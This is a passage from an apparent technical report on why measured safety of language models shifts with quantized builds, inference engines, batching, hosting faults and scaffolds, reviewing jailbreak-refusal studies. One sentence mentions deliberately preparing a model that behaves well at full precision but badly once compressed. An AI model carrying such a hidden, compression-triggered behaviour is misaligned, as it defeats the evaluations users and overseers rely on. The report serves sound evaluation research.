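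Both methods search for the rounding that least changes each layer's output on the calibration text. That text is usually generic, so refusals have little or no influence on the rounding.

### Quality holds while refusals fall

A deployer will probably check a quantized build's quality first, and may skip the safety tests if the quality looks fine. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format. These covered six models of up to about 7 billion weights, seven GGUF precision levels, five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds. Kadadekar ran each combination on about 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts.

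Kadadekar classed a row as "hidden danger" if quality stayed within 2 pp of the baseline or improved while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 pp. Nine rows met this definition, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ rows. A tenth came close, with a slightly larger loss of quality. Quality here means BERTScore, which compares a model's output with a reference text:

| Model | Format | Change in quality (pp) | Change in refusal rate (pp) |
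|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S (3-bit GGUF) | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K (2-bit GGUF) | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B (near case) | Q2_K (2-bit GGUF) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

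A company that screened on quality would probably have approved all ten. These rows are better evidence than the paper's other headline result, that each of the 36 pairings of a quality metric with a safety metric correlates positively in some models and negatively in others. If quality and safety were unrelated, a given pairing would have mixed signs across six models about 97% of the time. The mixed signs therefore don't show that quality and safety move in opposite directions in some models, but they don't support using one as a proxy for the other.

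To check the judge, Gemma 3 12B, Kadadekar had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 outputs. The two models' labels matched on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten rows changed category. The size of the losses is less certain. With Gemma's labels, the largest change in any GPTQ row was 51 pp, not 68 pp, and no Q3_K_S row changed by more than 8.2 pp. That would put the Llama row in the table below the 10 pp threshold. Both judges are language models, and no human checked the labels.

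The quantization method and the software also changed together. The GGUF builds ran on llama.cpp, the AWQ builds on AutoAWQ and the GPTQ builds on AutoGPTQ, so some of the lost refusals may come from the software rather than from rounding. The prompts were also single messages in English. The argument against the shortcut still withstands most of these limitations, because the quality scores didn't reveal the loss of refusals, whatever caused it.

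Kadadekar also tried a screen that takes less work, an index of how much the opening words of a build's refusals had changed. It flagged all ten rows and put 23 of the 45 compressed builds in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the index's features and cutoffs using these same rows. A deployer also has to run harmful prompts to compute the index, so it saves little work beyond judging the responses.

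### What changes when nothing should

The losses in Kadadekar's table don't show whether a build is a disturbed copy, since any damage of that size might have the same effect. Kaya (2026) tested this in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, using three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B). Each comparison was paired, meaning the original and the build received the same prompts. Kaya registered the main tests before collecting the data and used greedy decoding.

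Kaya ran two kinds of test on the models. In the "forced start", Kaya began the model's answer to each of 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, then let the model continue. This tests how easily the model stops refusing once its reply has begun to comply. In the "free start", the model generated its entire reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts.

Kaya first ran a null comparison, which tests a change that should not matter. 8-bit builds suit this purpose because their rounding steps are about 17 times finer than at 4 bits (255 intervals across the range instead of 15) and they predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. Yet only 8%, 35% and 7% of the three models' forced-start replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. Rerunning the original weights on 100 prompts reproduced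 every reply exactly, so the software did not cause these differences. The rates of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, and all three 95% intervals included zero.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a paper on quantized models that use tools, offers an explanation that fits these flips. Let $m$ be the margin by which the model's preferred option beats the alternative, for instance "I" over "Sure" as the first word. Rounding adds a small disturbance $\eta$, so the new margin is

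$$m' = m + \eta$$

and the choice flips if $m'$ has the opposite sign to $m$. A large margin survives almost any small disturbance, but a margin near zero can flip either way. Many forced-start replies sit near that boundary, and with a small and balanced disturbance, the flips toward harm and away from it roughly cancel.

So a changed answer to one prompt is poor evidence that compression has affected safety. About 57 of 562 verdicts changed in the 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, and an evaluator might call it a different model on that basis, but its rate of harmful replies hardly moved. Measured by that rate, the 8-bit builds differ only slightly from the originals.

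### Two shifts in opposite directions

At 4 bits, the compliance rate changed for two of the three models. Kaya's default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts in the free start, compared with 45.0% for the original. It stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13, a net drop of 41 out of 400, or 10.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). In the forced start, its rate didn't change.

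Qwen2.5-3B did the reverse. Its 4-bit build showed no significant shift in the free start, but in the forced start it continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. Human labels gave a larger and much less precise increase of 19.4 pp, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Most of the gap probably comes from replies that hit the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, which the human labels counted as harmful more often than the judge did. (Kaya was the only human annotator.)

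Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test. On an earlier set of 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit build had complied 10.0 percentage points more often, but on the 400 new prompts the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Without the second set, the earlier result could easily have been reported as a third shift.

The evidence suggests that the Llama build is no safer than the original, though it may look safer. Its refusal rate was also 5.7 percentage points higher on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the build reacts more strongly to a style of writing and is no better at recognizing harm.

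### This rounding error or any rounding error

Kaya then asked whether any change of the same size would have moved the models in the same way. If $W$ is a table of original weights and $E$ is its rounding error, the 4-bit build has weights $W + E$. Kaya built altered 16-bit copies with weights

$$W + aE$$

for several values of $a$. In the four-weight example, $E$ is (0, −0.03, +0.04, +0.04). With $a = -1$, the mirror image, the weights become −0.80, 0.36, 0.02 and −0.18. Each is exactly as far from its original value as in the 4-bit build, but on the other side. Kaya also made three copies with the errors shuffled within each group and three with random noise of the same overall size.

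The table shows the change in harmful replies for Qwen2.5-3B (forced start) and in compliance for Llama-3.2-3B (free start). Likelihood loss measures how much less probable the original model's replies to harmless prompts are under each build. A loss of 0.10 means each token is about 10% less probable on average.

| Weights | Qwen: likelihood loss | Qwen: shift (pp) | Llama: likelihood loss | Llama: shift (pp) |
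|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored error ($a = -1$) | 0.131 | −3.0 | 0.061 | +3.7 |
| Half the error ($a = ½$) | 0.033 | +2.7 | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| Actual 4-bit build ($a = 1$) | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Twice the error ($a = 2$) | 0.855 | +10.7 | 0.224 | −17.8 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | 0.164 | +0.4 | 0.066 | −1.1 |

Reversing the rounding error reversed the estimated shift, and enlarging the error made the shift larger. Shuffled and random errors produced shifts that averaged close to zero. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift comes from the specific rounding error, not from a general effect of errors that size.

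The averages are tentative, because six draws per model are few and neither mirrored build by itself differed significantly from the original. The three shuffled copies of Llama also shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 pp, about half the real effect on average, so something besides the exact pattern may contribute. One of the random-noise copies shifted by +6.5 pp. An average near zero therefore doesn't mean that a typical disturbance of this size is harmless, since some individual copies shifted a lot, in directions nobody could have predicted.

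This matters for a deployer, who ships one build and not an average of six. The rounding error is random only in that nobody chose it. Once the conversion program has run, every user's copy contains the same error, and it affects every prompt. It therefore acts as a systematic error, meaning one that stays the same when the measurement is repeated, and testing more prompts won't average it away. By this test, the two 4-bit builds that shifted are different models from their originals, at least if a difference of 6 to 10 pp matters to the user.

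### Why bits and likelihood fail as predictors

Builds with the same number of bits per weight behaved differently, so a deployer can't infer the risk from that number alone. Kaya's default build and AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B both use 4.50 bits per weight. The default build complied 10.3 pp less often than the original model, while the AWQ build complied 1.0 pp more often, which is no detectable change. At 5.00 bits, a build of Qwen2.5-3B with groups of 32 shifted by +4.1 pp in the forced start, while llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, also at 5.00 bits, didn't shift significantly.

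Likelihood loss is no better at predicting these changes. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, reduced likelihood the most in every model but left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start rate unchanged. In the default format, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least likelihood of the three models but had the largest free-start shift.

The table of altered copies suggests why. The original's own replies are close to the text to which it assigns the highest probability, so a small change to its weights in any direction tends to make them less likely. For small errors, the loss grows roughly with $a^2$, while the shift in compliance grows roughly with $a$ and changes sign with it. A deployer therefore can't tell the direction of a shift from the likelihood loss. The loss also shrinks faster than the shift. Halving Llama's rounding error removed almost nine-tenths of the likelihood loss but less than half of the shift.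 A deployer who measured a loss of 0.005 would probably pass that copy without further checks, although it complied 5.8 pp less often.

Likelihood checks still catch gross failures. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B lost 9.3 on this measure, which means the conversion had failed. Different methods also tend to damage likelihood on the same inputs. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found an average correlation of 0.82 between the errors of pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods. The refusal shifts Kaya measured were not similarly consistent across methods.

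Measurements inside the model haven't provided a substitute so far. Earlier work found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's internal activations. Kaya found that the real rounding errors moved both models along that direction as predicted, but several builds whose behaviour stayed the same also moved along it. Kadadekar tried four internal measurements, and none identified the dangerous rows.

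### Why audits disagree

The safest quantization method differs between models. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 1,067 questions. Among the 4-bit methods, QUIK was the safest for Llama (93.3% safe answers, against 93.1% for the original) and the least safe for Mistral (76.4%, against 84.8%). A 2-bit build of Llama made with AQLM gave a higher share of safe answers (89.0%) than a 4-bit build made with QuIP# (84.4%). A later version of the study covers 66 quantized variants and finds that no method is consistently the safest.

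Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, reached a gloomier conclusion. All four methods they tested on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B made the models less safe. Some of their numbers need careful reading. Their baseline table gives Llama-2 an attack success rate of 0.3%, and their results table gives its 4-bit AWQ build 42.4%. But they tested the AWQ build at a high sampling temperature, at which the original model already scored 29.8%. The like-for-like increase is 12.6 pp, and most of the apparent jump comes from sampling. (Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, study the two changes together.)

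The other three methods in that study involve further training, which plain rounding does not. With harmless training data, their 4-bit builds of Llama-2 had attack success rates of 18.5%, 16.9% and 42.3%, and their 8-bit builds had rates of 17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7%. If rounding were the main cause, the much finer 8-bit steps should have lowered the rates considerably more, so the training is the more likely cause. With ten harmful examples as the assisting data instead, the 4-bit AQLM build reached 77.4%. This fits *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which concludes from earlier work that methods with training tend to weaken safety, while results for compression after training remain inconclusive.

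Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama 3.2 3B but got different results. In Kadadekar's audit, the AWQ and GPTQ builds refused 22.7 and 20.9 pp less often than the baseline. In Kaya's, the AWQ build's compliance didn't change significantly and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 pp less often. Although the model and methods have the same names in both papers, the builds were made with different tools, run on different software and tested with different prompts, so either result could be correct for its own build and test. The papers agree more closely on Q4_K_M, which changed refusals by less than 3 pp in all six of Kadadekar's models and caused no significant shift in either of Kaya's two. That is encouraging for llama.cpp users, though Kadadekar's protocol still rejected one of the six builds.

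Quantization can also be exploited deliberately, by someone who prepares a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed.

### Naming the build

The term "4-bit" is too vague to define what an evaluation measures. In Kaya's free-start test, which used one set of prompts and one judge, 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B complied with between about 29% (MXFP4) and about 46% (AWQ) of jailbreak prompts. Reporting a rate for "the 4-bit version" without naming the build therefore leaves a definitional uncertainty of about 17 percentage points.

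The report should instead identify the build closely enough for someone else to obtain or recreate it. Kaya's main Llama build, for example, can be described as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from a checkpoint whose SHA-256 hash (a fingerprint computed from the file) begins 95517177f472, converted with mlx-lm 0.32.2 by plain rounding to 4 bits in groups of 64. The report should also identify the calibration text for an AWQ or GPTQ build, and the training data for any build that involved training. If the evaluator has the converted file, the hash of that file is the best identifier, because two people can follow the same description and produce different files.

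Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit build shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests. If memory is too limited for 8 bits, the deployer has to compare the chosen build with its original on the same prompts, using an 8-bit build as the null comparison. This is feasible for small models. All of Kaya's logged runs took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory, and a company that ships a single build would need only a fraction of those runs.

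## Serving software: the same weights on different engines and hosts

Even when an evaluator has identified a build by its file hash, the score depends on the software that runs it. Kaya reran the original weights on 100 prompts and got identical replies, but used only one engine on one computer. A different engine or a busy server can produce different text from the same weights, even under greedy decoding. Rounding causes some of these differences, but the largest mostly come from settings the user didn't choose.

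### Why identical weights give different text

A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format whose numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

$$\begin{aligned}(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 &\;\to\; 0.0043 + 1 \;\to\; 1.0078\\ (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 &\;\to\; 1 + 0.0027 \;\to\; 1\end{aligned}$$

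In the first line, the two small numbers add up to more than half a step, so the total rounds up. In the second, each small number is less than half a step, so adding it to 1 still gives 1. With 32-bit numbers (FP32), both orders give the same total.

Running a language model involves sums with thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and then combines the results. Servers also batch requests, processing several users' prompts together to save time. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), written by the developers of the SGLang engine, explains that batch size affects how the GPU splits its sums. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different results depending on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, considers this varying load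 the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers (quoted by Simon Willison, 2025).

Like the rounding in a quantized build, these small differences change the chosen token only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and every later token depended on that word. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, so they encounter more near-ties and diverge more.

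Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points (pp) across the 12 setups in BF16, and zero in FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 pp. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.0 pp. Rounding seems to act much like random sampling here, changing many individual answers but moving the average less when the test is longer.

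*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching also changes refusals. In the first experiment, on three small models with greedy decoding, the automatic scorer found that batching changed 0.51% of safety verdicts and 0.14% of capability verdicts. A manual review of 63 changed cases found only 17 real changes of behaviour. Most of the rest were reworded refusals that the scorer had misread. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, close to the capability rate, although only one person did the review.

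An extension to 15 models found no general tendency for safety verdicts to change more often than capability verdicts. Between 0.00% and 2.39% of each model's safety verdicts changed, again according to an automatic scorer. A refusal rate can't move by more than the share of verdicts that change, so batching could have moved any of these models' refusal rates by at most about 2.4 percentage points. Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel, and in the extension 159 verdicts went from compliance to refusal while 81 went from refusal to compliance.

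A third experiment tested whether the content of the other prompts in a batch matters. It found no overall effect, but it could only have detected one of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and 28 of the 31 changes it recorded were towards compliance. Kadadekar could confirm that the prompts had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. A small effect is therefore still possible, and it might matter to a service with millions of users.

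### Five engines and a reference

Differences between whole engines are much larger. Pape and colleagues ran five models with 4 to 30 billion weights on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They kept the weights at 16 bits, used greedy decoding on one type of GPU, and processed one prompt at a time to rule out batching. They also applied each model's chat template outside the engine. The four benchmarks covered science (GPQA Diamond), arithmetic (GSM8K), factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

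The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores, in percentage points:

| Model | GPQA | GSM8K | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.6 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The often-quoted gap of 16.6 percentage points is the largest of 20, and half of them are smaller than 3.5 points. Many answers still changed in some of the comparisons with small gaps. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model gave a different final answer on Ollama than on transformers for 27% of the questions, more than 360 out of 1,319.

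Each configuration ran with 12 random seeds, and most configurations got exactly the same score on all 12 runs. This agreement doesn't make the scores more certain as facts about the model, because the engine affects every run in the same way. Its effect is a systematic error, like the rounding error in a quantized build, and an evaluator who uses only one engine will never notice it.

Pape and colleagues also ran a jailbreak test, which is closer to the refusal rate in the running example. They used prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the prompts on every engine. The DeepSeek model's attack success rate differed by 8.9 pp between its best and worst engines. JailbreakBench's standard set has 100 harmful requests, so this gap would amount to about nine of them. The gap shows that the score on these prompts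 depends on the engine, but it is weak evidence that the same engine would do worse on a new set. Pape and colleagues looked for causes only on GSM8K and GPQA, so the cause of the jailbreak gap is unknown.

### Correctable defaults and numerical drift

Two default settings explain most of the largest gaps. One adds a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that should appear once at the start of the input for some models. Ollama added this token even in raw mode, when Pape and colleagues had already applied the template, so the prompt presumably began with two. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Removing the extra token raised Llama's GSM8K score on Ollama from 74.3% to 82.6%, and DeepSeek's on LMDeploy from 73.5% to 78.2%.

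Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default. This lowers the score of any token that has already appeared, typically by dividing a positive score by 1.1. It may keep a chatbot from repeating itself, but solving an arithmetic problem requires writing the same numbers several times. Removing the penalty raised DeepSeek's score on Ollama from 61.9% to 73.5%, and removing only the extra start token raised it to 69.2%. Together, these gains exceed the 16.6 pp gap to the reference, so making both changes must either improve the score by less than the sum of the gains or push it above the reference.

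With LMDeploy's start token corrected and Ollama left out, the DeepSeek scores on GSM8K run from 78.2% to 78.5%. The 16.6 pp gap therefore comes mostly from the default behavior of LMDeploy and Ollama. Changing engines does not always change the score that much, but anyone who tested the model on Ollama with its default settings would have got the low score.

GPQA looks different. Without Ollama, the DeepSeek scores there still run from 31.3% to 35.9%, and removing LMDeploy's extra token changed nothing. The test has 198 questions, so this gap is nine questions. Pape and colleagues attribute such differences to numerical drift, and found several features that contribute to it:

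- **Prefix caching.** The engine keeps its intermediate results for the opening text that many prompts share. This changes how the GPU splits up its sums. Turning caching off changed DeepSeek's GPQA score by +3.5 pp on Ollama and −0.5 pp on llama.cpp.
- **CUDA graphs.** The engine records a series of GPU operations and launches them together. Turning this off raised Llama's GPQA score on SGLang by 1.5 pp and lowered DeepSeek's on vLLM by the same amount.
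- **Kernels.** These are the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU. When two tokens had exactly the same score, LMDeploy's kernel picked whichever one a parallel search happened to return, while the reference always took the one with the lower number. Making LMDeploy follow the reference's rule changed DeepSeek's GPQA score by −3.5 pp and left Llama's unchanged.

None of these features consistently raised or lowered scores. That fits the small gaps in the GSM8K column for the three Qwen models, whose templates have no start token, because answers that change in both directions largely cancel out over 1,319 questions. The drift built up gradually from one layer of the model to the next.

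The gaps between engines persisted when other parts of the setup changed. The largest gap was 17.2 pp on a different type of GPU, and the gaps were nearly the same with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. However, the ranking of the models on each engine matched the reference's in 19 of 20 comparisons, and the exception involved two models with close GPQA scores. No engine was best for every model, so an evaluator can't avoid the problem by choosing the most accurate one.

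### When the engine hardly matters

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, found that one model may be nearly immune to a change that seriously affects another. They tested three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights and used direct calls to Hugging Face's software as the baseline. Their six benchmarks included two tests of social bias, BBQ and StereoSet. The table gives the average distance from the baseline under greedy decoding, on a scale where the best possible score is 100:

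| Model | Hugging Face pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

For Gemma, a buyer could probably ignore the choice of framework under greedy decoding. For Llama, vLLM was harmless, but LangChain made a 4.9-point difference. LangChain is a library that formats prompts and passes them to a model, which in this experiment was the same copy running in the same Hugging Face software. The arithmetic was therefore identical, so the difference must come from how LangChain handled the prompt. Ollama's figure combines the effects of several changes, including its converted copy of the weights.

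Masoudian and colleagues attribute the 2.5-point difference for Qwen on vLLM to vLLM's different kernels, but the repetition penalty is at least as plausible a cause. Their table of default settings lists a penalty of 1.1 for Qwen in the Hugging Face software and 1.0 in vLLM, while Llama and Gemma have 1.0 in both. For greedy mode, they report fixing the temperature, seed and maximum length but don't mention the penalty. If they kept the defaults, Qwen is the only model whose penalty changed under vLLM, and also the only one for which vLLM made much difference.

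Under greedy decoding, Llama's bias scores differed between frameworks by an average of 3.7 points, and its factual scores by 1.2. Qwen's bias scores differed by 0.7 points and its factual scores by 1.7. So an evaluator can't assume that safety tests are generally more or less sensitive to the framework than other tests.

The differences between frameworks grew when Masoudian and colleagues let each framework use its own default settings. The variance between frameworks was 0.00074 under greedy decoding and 0.00190 with the defaults. From the ratio of these numbers, they estimate that the framework itself accounts for about 39% of the disagreement between frameworks, not 39% of any model's score. They caution that the framework and its default settings may interact, so the split is approximate.

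One of those defaults, the limit on output length, would ruin a refusal test. Unless the user set a limit, vLLM stopped after 16 new tokens and the Hugging Face software after 20, while Ollama had no limit. Sixteen tokens is enough for "I can't help with that" but not for a usable fraud message. A judge that looks for harmful content would find very little of it, and the model would seem much safer than it is.

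### Requests that never reach the model

A serving fault can also look like a decision by the model. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) set out to measure how often small models produce a valid tool call, the structured message with which an agent asks a program to do something. For Phi-3 and Gemma-3, Ollama rejected every request that included a list of tools, because the models' templates didn't declare tool support. The test program retried without success, then saved a generic error message as the model's response. A simple count would then give both models a valid tool-call rate of 0%, although neither had run.

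The models could make tool calls. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in ordinary text instead, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 produced valid calls on 100% of its turns. The weights that Ollama had rejected also ran on llama.cpp with the original request. With default settings, vLLM rejected tool requests for both models Tang and Zheng tried on it, while SGLang accepted them but returned the call as plain text. These results apply to the versions tested, since a new release may change which models Ollama accepts.

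Such an error would be worse in a safety test. Suppose the evaluator counts how often an agent uses its tools to send a fraudulent message. An agent whose requests all fail sends none, so it gets a perfect score. The evaluator would expose the fault by including harmless tasks that require the same tools, because the agent would fail those too. Searching the logs for the error text would also work, if the evaluator knows what to look for.

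Tang and Zheng also show how much the averaging method matters when an agent gets stuck in a loop. The smallest Qwen model's rate of valid calls was 85% across all turns but only 34% when each episode counted equally. Seven of its eight episodes ended within two turns, and a single 41-turn episode supplied most of the data. An evaluator measuring the rate of harmful actions has to choose between the same two averages, and one looping agent could dominate the average across all turns.

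### Models on someone else's servers

With a hosted model, the evaluator no longer controls the engine. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that users of hosted open-weight models are using a provider-specific service that varies over time. The model's name identifies only part of that service. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, found surprisingly different scores on a mathematics test when it ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on different hosts. Each score was an average over 32 runs, so ordinary sampling noise is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

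Even a developer that serves its own model can have this problem without knowing. In August and September 2025, three faults reduced the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's account:

1. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in). It affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31.
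2. A wrong setting on some servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the choice of tokens. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
3. A bug in the compiler for the same chips interfered with a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The first fault affected Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with a growing impact from August 29, according to Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic stated that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand. The company runs its models on three kinds of hardware and says it holds them to strict standards of equivalence, but those standards did not prevent the faults.

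Anthropic wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also kept engineers from looking at many of the bad answers.

A refusal test could miss a fault like this. Suppose a model normally refuses 95% of harmful requests but only 85% of those that go to the wrong server. These rates are invented, since nobody appears to have measured how the faults affected refusals. In the worst hour, the overall rate would be 0.84 × 95 + 0.16 × 85 = 93.4%. The drop of 1.6 pp is smaller than the sampling error of about 2 pp on a test with 400 prompts, yet the model would be three times as likely not to refuse a harmful request that went to the wrong server.

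A request router such as OpenRouter offers many models through one interface and passes each request to one of several hosts. For *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) used OpenRouter to label the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence, with eight models on 33 hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. When the researchers ran models on their own hardware at a temperature of zero, the labels never changed.

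Getting the same label 100 times in a row is a demanding standard. If every draw had the same small chance $p$ of an odd label, then 26% of sentences would pass when

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.26, \qquad p \approx 1.3\%$$

So even the worst figure doesn't necessarily mean that the average result was unstable, because results probably never change for clear sentences and change often for ambiguous ones. The same is likely true of harmful requests, and a user who keeps trying will benefit from the ambiguous ones.

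Higton and colleagues found that for five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within providers rather than between them, so choosing one host would not have solved the problem. This variance also affects evaluators who use a hosted language model as their judge, because labelling sentences is much like labelling answers. If they score the same 400 saved answers twice, they may get two slightly different refusal rates.

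### What an evaluator can fix

An evaluator who runs the engine can correct the defaults most reliably by logging the exact tokens that reach the model, comparing them with the published template, and then setting the repetition penalty, temperature and maximum length explicitly. This takes almost no effort and would have removed most of the largest gaps that Pape and colleagues found.

Removing the numerical drift slows the engine down. Batch-invariant kernels always add numbers in the same order, however many requests share the batch. Kadadekar used vLLM to rerun 55 prompts whose verdicts had earlier changed with batching. The verdict changed for 22 with the ordinary kernels and for none with the batch-invariant ones. In SGLang's tests, some prompts produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, but only one each in its deterministic mode. LMSYS reported that this mode was about 34%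 slower on average. In September 2025, it didn't yet work for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

These kernels make results repeatable on one type of GPU, but results may still differ between types. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tries to solve this problem with ReproFuse, a system that restricts the arithmetic to operations that every chip rounds in the same way. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in FP32, which makes near-ties less likely to flip.

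Deterministic tests are slower, and they also miss answers that users will get if the phone app's host uses ordinary kernels. Adding the numbers in a fixed order makes the answer repeatable, but that order is no more correct than the others. Deterministic runs are good for finding out whether a change in the system prompt caused a change in refusals. To estimate how often users get a harmful answer, it is better to repeat each prompt on the ordinary kernels at realistic load.

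Other differences can't be removed without abandoning the engine, so the evaluator can only report which engine it was. Researchers often leave readers unable to find out. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and identified 9,018 in which the researchers had run open-weight models. The outcomes were:

| What a reader can find | Papers | Share |
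|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub with a file listing the required software | 3,860 | 43% |
| Code on GitHub without such a file | 1,778 | 20% |
| A link to code or a project page elsewhere, which the survey didn't inspect | 663 | 7% |
| No usable code, but the text names the engine | 1,000 | 11% |
| No usable code, and the text doesn't name the engine | 1,717 | 19% |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because such files often omit version numbers, and defaults can change between versions. In the second row, the code itself may reveal the engine, so the situation may be somewhat better than the row suggests. The shares are approximate, since manual checks of 50 papers at each stage matched the language model's results 88% to 96% of the time.

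An evaluator testing a hosted model may not know the configuration they need to report. All 51 managed hosting platforms in Pape and colleagues' survey of engines were proprietary. An outsider sees a model name, a response and perhaps a version label, but not the batch size, the type of chip, the state of the cache, the build, or whether a router tried a second host after the first failed. Repeating the test on different days shows how much the results vary, but not why. Some developers check other companies' hosting of their models, as Moonshot does with its Kimi Vendor Verifier, but an outside evaluator who found a 5 pp drop in refusals still couldn't tell whether a new build or a broken template had caused it.

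## Scaffolds and answer formats

A scaffold changes the prompt itself, which a change of inference engine normally doesn't do. It can add instructions, call the model several times and pass on only part of the user's text at each call. Most safety benchmarks use a single prompt and a single answer, without a scaffold. The phone app has a scaffold, so the developer's 95% might not hold for it even if the app company ran the tested build on the tested engine.

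In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much three common scaffolds change six models' scores on safety benchmarks.

### One question, four setups

This made-up question follows the style of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias: "A 24-year-old and a 70-year-old asked a bank clerk about the bank's new app. Who found it hard to use? (A) The 24-year-old. (B) The 70-year-old. (C) Not enough information." The correct answer is C because the text doesn't say who found the app hard to use. Choosing B would reflect a stereotype.

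With direct prompting, the evaluator sends all of this in one call and reads off the letter.
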